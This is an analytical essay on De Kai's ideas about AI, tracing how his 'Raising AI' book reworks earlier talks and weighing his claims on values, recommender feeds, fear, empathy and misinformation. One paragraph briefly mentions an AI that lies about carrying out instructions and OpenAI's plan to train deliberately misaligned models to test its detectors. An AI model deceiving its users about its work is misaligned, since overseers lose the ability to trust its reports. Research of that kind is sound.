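De Kai blamed the field's habit of turning every problem into an objective function, a numerical goal that an AI optimizes through up to billions of small choices. This approach suits detecting abnormal chest X-rays, because doctors broadly agree on what the system should find. He cited one system that detected 99% of them, more than human radiologists did. He doubted that anyone could write a comparable function for everything people value.

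A function can include conflicting goals, but someone has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one post scores 0.9 for free expression and 0.2 for safety, while another scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the two goals count equally, the second post ranks higher, 0.6 to 0.55. If free expression gets 60% of the weight, the first ranks higher, 0.62 to 0.58. More data might improve the four scores, but it can't determine the weights, which are a moral and political choice. To that extent, De Kai's objection is sound.

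It applies less well to alignment research as a whole. He quoted OpenAI as asking how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans "follow human objectives", but the original wording in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) was "follow human intent". Objectives suggest a settled list of what humanity wants, while intent can mean what one person wants from a specific request. An AI that misunderstands its instructions, or lies about whether it carried them out, is a problem for people on both sides of the argument over gun rights. OpenAI therefore planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests could catch them.

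Researchers also study disagreement over values directly, as Liu and colleagues did with their survey questions. OpenAI said it was working with experts from several disciplines on the wider social problems, separately from the new team. None of this fully answers De Kai's question, since an AI that follows instructions perfectly still needs a rule for whose instructions to follow. But any answer would also need the technical work, because a political compromise is of little use if developers can't make an AI follow it.

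In the 2023 essay, De Kai calls AIs "an everyday part of our society", which is close to his 2019 description of them as members of society, but he doesn't call them children or mention raising them. He had asked every user in 2019 to set a better example, but he now directed his demands mainly at AI companies, researchers and regulators, and by "all of us" he meant AI experts, Silicon Valley influencers and big media. The change may simply reflect the essay's subject, a boardroom conflict. His question about alignment is still a problem for his earlier argument, because if people can't agree on their goals, telling them to pass on good values doesn't settle which values an AI should learn.

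## What the 2025 book kept, changed and added

In July 2019, dotmagazine announced the book as *Artificial Children*. It came out on 3 June 2025 as *Raising AI: An Essential Guide to Parenting Our Future*. The title changed from De Kai's name for AIs to the job he gives people. He doesn't explain the change in the preface, the published excerpts or his interviews from around publication.

The organisers in San Miguel de Allende still used the old title, probably in 2023, but the library record at the front of De Kai's *Raising AI* (2025), dated 2 January 2025, has the new one. He signed the preface a week later. Shortly before publication, he told his newsletter's subscribers that "the past ten years of writing have been quite a slog", according to Reletter's *Raising AI by De Kai*. If he meant this book, he began it in about 2015, which is also when he says he had his Oppenheimer moment.

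### What survived from the talks

Parts of the book are very close to the El Gouna speech. Rowan quoted De Kai in 2018 as calling AIs "influential learning imitative members of society". In *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator*, De Kai (2025) called them "integral, active, influential, learning, imitative, and creative members of our society". He also repeated his claim that they do more than most people to determine which ideas and memes spread. The match makes Rowan's report look more reliable, since Rowan wrote it seven years before the book came out.

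In the same excerpt, De Kai writes that AI "has shifted from nature to nurture". This restates his 2019 point that current systems learn instead of following rules, and it leaves out what a developer fixes before the learning starts. In chapter 13 of *Raising AI*, he traces the attention-seeking of feeds to companies that train them to maximise attention for advertising and sales. Users did not teach feeds this behaviour, so in his terms it looks more like nature.

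The book also kept his doubts about fixed rules and gave more argument for them. In *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI*, an article adapted from the book, De Kai starts from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argues that such laws constantly conflict, and that the number of possible contradictions explodes beyond three or four laws. Ten laws do form 45 pairs, and 1,013 groups of two or more. But his main example involves only one law. A self-driving vehicle can hit five people or swerve and hit one, and Asimov's First Law forbids a robot both to injure a human and to let one come to harm through inaction. The vehicle breaks one half of the law if it swerves and the other half if it stays on course. Even a single simple rule can therefore fail, which is arguably a more serious problem for rule-writers than a conflict between several rules.

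After the vehicle example, De Kai asks readers whether they would know what to teach their own children in such cases, and then reuses his 2023 list of goals on which people disagree. In 2023 he presented this disagreement mainly as a problem for the AI industry and its regulators, but in the book it is also a problem for parents. He adds that feeds and chatbots mostly act by communicating, and that it is very hard to judge whether telling someone something, or withholding it, will cause harm.

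Chapter 13 contains a partial answer. De Kai asks people what an AI should show someone who searches for claims that climate change is a Chinese hoax. Nearly everyone wants some balance, he reports, but few will name a proportion, and when he presses them, their answers form a bell curve. He gives no numbers for this informal survey. He then suggests that AIs should choose by criteria such as empirical verifiability, logical consistency and expert consensus. These would work well for a search about a flat Earth. They would help much less with deciding how much liberty to give up for the collective good, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about that.

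In the book, De Kai still holds that parents should ensure their artificial children are mindful. He is also clearer than in his 2018 interview about what kind of consciousness he means. According to Mindplex Magazine, he sets metaphysical consciousness aside because nobody can measure it, and uses operational concepts instead. A mindful AI in this sense wouldn't need feelings.

### From three-year-old to tween

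In El Gouna in 2018, De Kai had compared AI unfavourably with a three-year-old. Around the book's publication in 2025, he told the Secure Talk Podcast that AIs were "largely unparented, feral, tweens", which would make them roughly 9 to 12. The first comparison was about ability, while "tween" refers to years of social influence, so the two ages don't trace AI's growth, even though a three-year-old in 2018 would have turned ten in 2025. De Kai said the neglect had been going on for 10 to 20 years. By that count, AIs would have been 3 to 13 years old in 2018 and 10 to 20 in 2025.

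Wu hadn't become much more impressed by what AI systems could do. On the same podcast he said that current AI was more like "artificial stupidity", though that no longer describes the systems of 2026. In the book, as quoted by Mindplex Magazine, he calls today's AI "still weak AI". He was worried by its combination of low ability and enormous influence.

The word "tween" also suggests that years of neglect have left lasting marks, as they would on a child. But a company can retrain or replace a recommender system, so ten bad years may be easier to undo than the metaphor implies, if the company wants to undo them. The harm to the people who used the system may not be as easy to undo.

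According to Mindplex Magazine, the book also suggests that earlier AIs may raise later ones, so people need to set a good course now. De Kai put this more starkly in his October 2025 talk, calling his listeners "the last generation of humans that gets to parent AIs", according to Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly*. He expected AIs in laboratories to do most of the parenting after that. The prediction is plausible, since developers already train models on text written by other models. If it comes true, ordinary users will have little say in how AIs are raised.

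### Gods, slaves and 800 billion children

The publisher's description on the Penguin Random House site reads, "AIs are not gods or slaves, but our children." De Kai explained on the podcast that people who call AI "just a tool" treat it as a mechanical slave, while Hollywood presents it as a malevolent god of the Greek kind. He had made the first point in 2018 with the washing machine and the second in 2023 with the AI overlords. Combining them makes seeing AI as a child look like the sensible middle position.

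Animals are another candidate for the middle, though. Kate Darling's book *The New Breed* compares robots to pets and draws on the history of domesticated animals, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* (2026), a review of De Kai's book posted on the forum LessWrong. Like a child, an animal learns from the people around it, and it has an owner who answers for what it does, so it may be a better comparison than a child for a company's product.

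The publisher also writes of 8 billion humans and "perhaps 800 billion AIs". On the podcast, De Kai got this figure by multiplying 8 billion people by at least a hundred AIs each. He gave the AIs of YouTube, Reddit, Netflix, Apple, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as examples. He didn't support the hundred with a count, and the total includes AIs for babies and for the roughly one person in four who isn't online.

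The bigger problem is that he counts the same system as a separate AI for each person who uses it. "Your YouTube AI" and your neighbour's are largely the same system working from two viewing histories. The 800 billion is therefore an estimate of pairings between people and systems, and there are far fewer separate systems. The figure suggests that everyone has a hundred children of their own, when billions of people share the same systems.

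These phrases could have been publicity copy. Another version of the publisher's text, in the Social Science Research Council's entry for De Kai's *Raising AI*, mentions artificial children but not gods, tweens or the number 800 billion. The podcast is better evidence that De Kai makes these claims himself.

### The preface on fear

*Fear and AI*, the excerpt in which De Kai recalls Google's ethics council, is the book's preface. It shows what the child metaphor adds to an argument he had already made without it. One of the preface's headings is nearly the same as the title of his talk in San Miguel de Allende, and much of its reasoning matches what he said in his 2023 interview.

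| Part of the argument | Interview in The Innovator, 2023 | Preface by De Kai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fear comes from | AI amplifies human fear | "Badly raised AIs" learn human fear and amplify it |
| Weapons | Individuals will get weapons of mass destruction | The same, with drones in five countries as examples and bioweapons to follow |
| What people should do | Grow up as a species | Become "parental guardians and role models" for AIs |
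| What should guide AI | Companies list unintended consequences and accept liability | Society works out guidelines for the AIs that choose what people see |
| How AI can help | Cultural translation | Cultural translation, as an aid to conscious cognitive empathy |

In the interview, AI simply amplified fear. The preface's phrase "badly raised" adds a cause, which is that people set AI a bad example, and this partly explains why it amplifies fear and gives each reader something to do. The metaphor of AI as a child wasn't new, and it may be missing from the interview because of the interviewer's questions.

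Some of the other additions rest on thin evidence. De Kai writes that fear evolved to be the strongest human emotion, stronger than anger, which is stronger than hope and love. His endnote cites only a 2007 news item from the University of Bath, about people who worried about their bodies and were motivated to get fit more by fear than by hope. For his forecast about the spread of bioweapons, he cites several sources, including a 2024 RAND Corporation study in which teams that planned attacks using language models did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. That study doesn't support his forecast, but models have improved a lot since, so it may still prove right. The drones are a stronger example, because armies and rebels were already using them.

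De Kai also appeals to fear in the preface, even as he calls for a "radical culture change away from fear". He tries to bring about that change by telling readers that someone is going to fire a weapon of mass destruction.

### Empathy with help from AI

De Kai's proposed remedy for fear is conscious cognitive empathy, which means deliberately taking the point of view of someone from another group. He distinguishes it from sympathy, in which a person reacts to someone else's feelings from their own perspective, and from reflexes such as wincing when a stranger falls. He argues that conscious empathy takes mental effort that people struggling to feed their families often can't spare. He wants AI to reduce that effort, just as the maps and contact books on his phone already save him mental effort.

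The aim goes back at least to the "cultural translation" of 2023, and in spirit to Wu's first translation system. The preface adds an explanation of why people need this help. On the Secure Talk Podcast, he illustrated the skill with the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man feels one part and takes it for the whole. An AI with what he calls the "translation mindset" would help each man understand what the others had found.

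The comparison with maps can also weaken his argument. De Kai said on the podcast that he is lost without Google Maps and has stopped remembering phone numbers. Those losses are minor, but if people handed over the work of understanding their opponents in the same way, they might become worse at it and would rely on a company's summary of what the other side thinks. He acknowledged the general danger and compared mental abilities to muscles that need exercise, but he didn't say how an empathy tool would exercise them.

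Understanding another group also doesn't guarantee goodwill towards it. Propagandists, for example, need to know how their audience sees the world. The preface contains no test of whether AI-assisted perspective-taking reduces hostility, although researchers could run one fairly easily by measuring people's attitudes to an opposing group before and after they use such a tool.

### Partial truths in Klagenfurt

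De Kai gave a similar warning in his TEDxKlagenfurt talk, without mentioning children. He asked the audience to imagine a video in which a dozen people beat up a couple, and then to imagine the preceding 20 seconds, in which the couple fired guns at an unarmed crowd. The short clip is genuine, so a fact-checker who looks only for fakes will pass it.

He argued that the usual division into misinformation, disinformation and malinformation has a gap. A claim can be true or false, and the person spreading it may or may not mean harm, which makes four combinations, but there are only three terms.

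| | Spread to cause harm | Spread carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Disinformation | Misinformation |
| Partial truth without crucial context | Malinformation | Neg-information |

De Kai considers neg-information the most dangerous of the four for democracies. He said partial truths are easier to believe than lies, and there are far more careless people than malicious ones. His example of a careless person is an "Uncle Mike" who keeps sharing misleading posts without checking them. The grid helps show the gap, but he gave no measurements for his claim that neg-information far outstrips the other kinds. Fact-checkers hadn't entirely ignored the problem. Since 2020, those working with Facebook have been able to label posts as "missing context".

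It is also hard to say which context is crucial. Another 20 seconds of the video might show the crowd attacking the couple first. The LessWrong reviewer accused De Kai of spreading neg-information himself when he wrote that the heads of big tech companies, including Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, had "actually begged for regulation". According to the review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, Bezos had offered to help the Trump administration cut federal rules, and Zuckerberg had signed a letter asking for European data rules that would suit Meta. But the reviewer left out Zuckerberg's public call for new internet regulation in 2019.

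De Kai's own definition also changes. In Klagenfurt, he used "neg-information" for the partial truth that ordinary people, such as Uncle Mike, pass on. In chapter 13, he uses the word, there spelt "neginformation", for the context that recommender algorithms have hidden.

It is uncertain whether the talk came before the book. TED lists the event for 28 May 2025, six days before publication, but Wörthersee's *TEDx Klagenfurt*, a page on a regional tourism site, gives 28 June. The June date was a Saturday and the May date a Wednesday, which slightly favours June. The organisers' own page, TEDxKlagenfurt's *TEDx Make*, omits De Kai from its list of the previous year's speakers, so it doesn't settle the question. On either date, he gave the talk months after signing the preface, so it wasn't an early draft of the book. He ended it with almost the same line as in the preface, that humanity will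 destroy humanity before AI gets the chance, but reached that conclusion without calling anyone a parent.

### Who the parents are

The LessWrong reviewer liked the idea of raising AI but disagreed with De Kai that users are the parents. The reviewer argued that being imitated doesn't make someone a parent, since children also copy siblings, classmates and neighbours. Parents take responsibility for a child, control its early surroundings and shape its values before it goes out into the world, and the reviewer thought users of AI could do none of this. The review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, instead describes the engineers who train a system as its early parents, the companies that deploy it as later ones, and users as the community it moves through. The reviewer compared De Kai, who has built AI himself, to an absentee parent who blames the environment for how his child turned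 out.

De Kai does make demands of builders. He told the podcast that engineers have great power and must not forget the responsibility that comes with it. In chapter 13, he calls for full transparency about how AIs decide what to hide, and rejects the companies' argument that their algorithms must stay trade secrets. He compares the companies to schools for "our artificial children" and tells parents not to be absent from the parent-teacher association. In his account, companies and regulators decide how to teach the AIs, but they need society to tell them what to aim for.

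This answers the charge that he excuses companies, but it doesn't put users in the position of parents. Companies create and own their AIs and earn advertising revenue from them, which schools don't do with their pupils. Parents who dislike a school can move their child elsewhere, whereas a user who leaves YouTube can't take its recommender system with them. Parents in a real PTA can also meet the teachers. Ten months after publication, the reviewer followed the book's link for readers who wanted to organise and found a subscription page for De Kai's newsletter.

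A case in chapter 13 also supports the reviewer. Caolan Robertson, a video maker whom organisations such as InfoWars had hired, learned that YouTube's AI promoted controversial videos. A viewer named Caleb followed such recommendations into conspiracy theories and needed help to get out five years later. Outsiders were able to influence what the AI showed because the company had trained it to seek attention. More careful clicking might have protected Caleb, but it would not have changed the AI's goal.

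At Georgetown, De Kai said that his work on regulation and guardrails "doesn't change the fact that we're the parental role models". He then told the AI specialists in the audience, "We control the training data." His "we" covers both the people who supply the data, who are nearly everyone online, and those who control it, who are mostly developers. Separating the two groups weakens his argument for personal responsibility.

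De Kai has a better argument for public responsibility. Decisions about what billions of people see shouldn't belong to a few companies with a financial interest in them, and citizens can press for rules even if their clicks change little. He came close to this view when he told the South China Morning Post that he preferred to think of AI as a "climate change challenge". People can't do much about the climate by cutting their own household's emissions, but they can vote for a government that regulates power stations.
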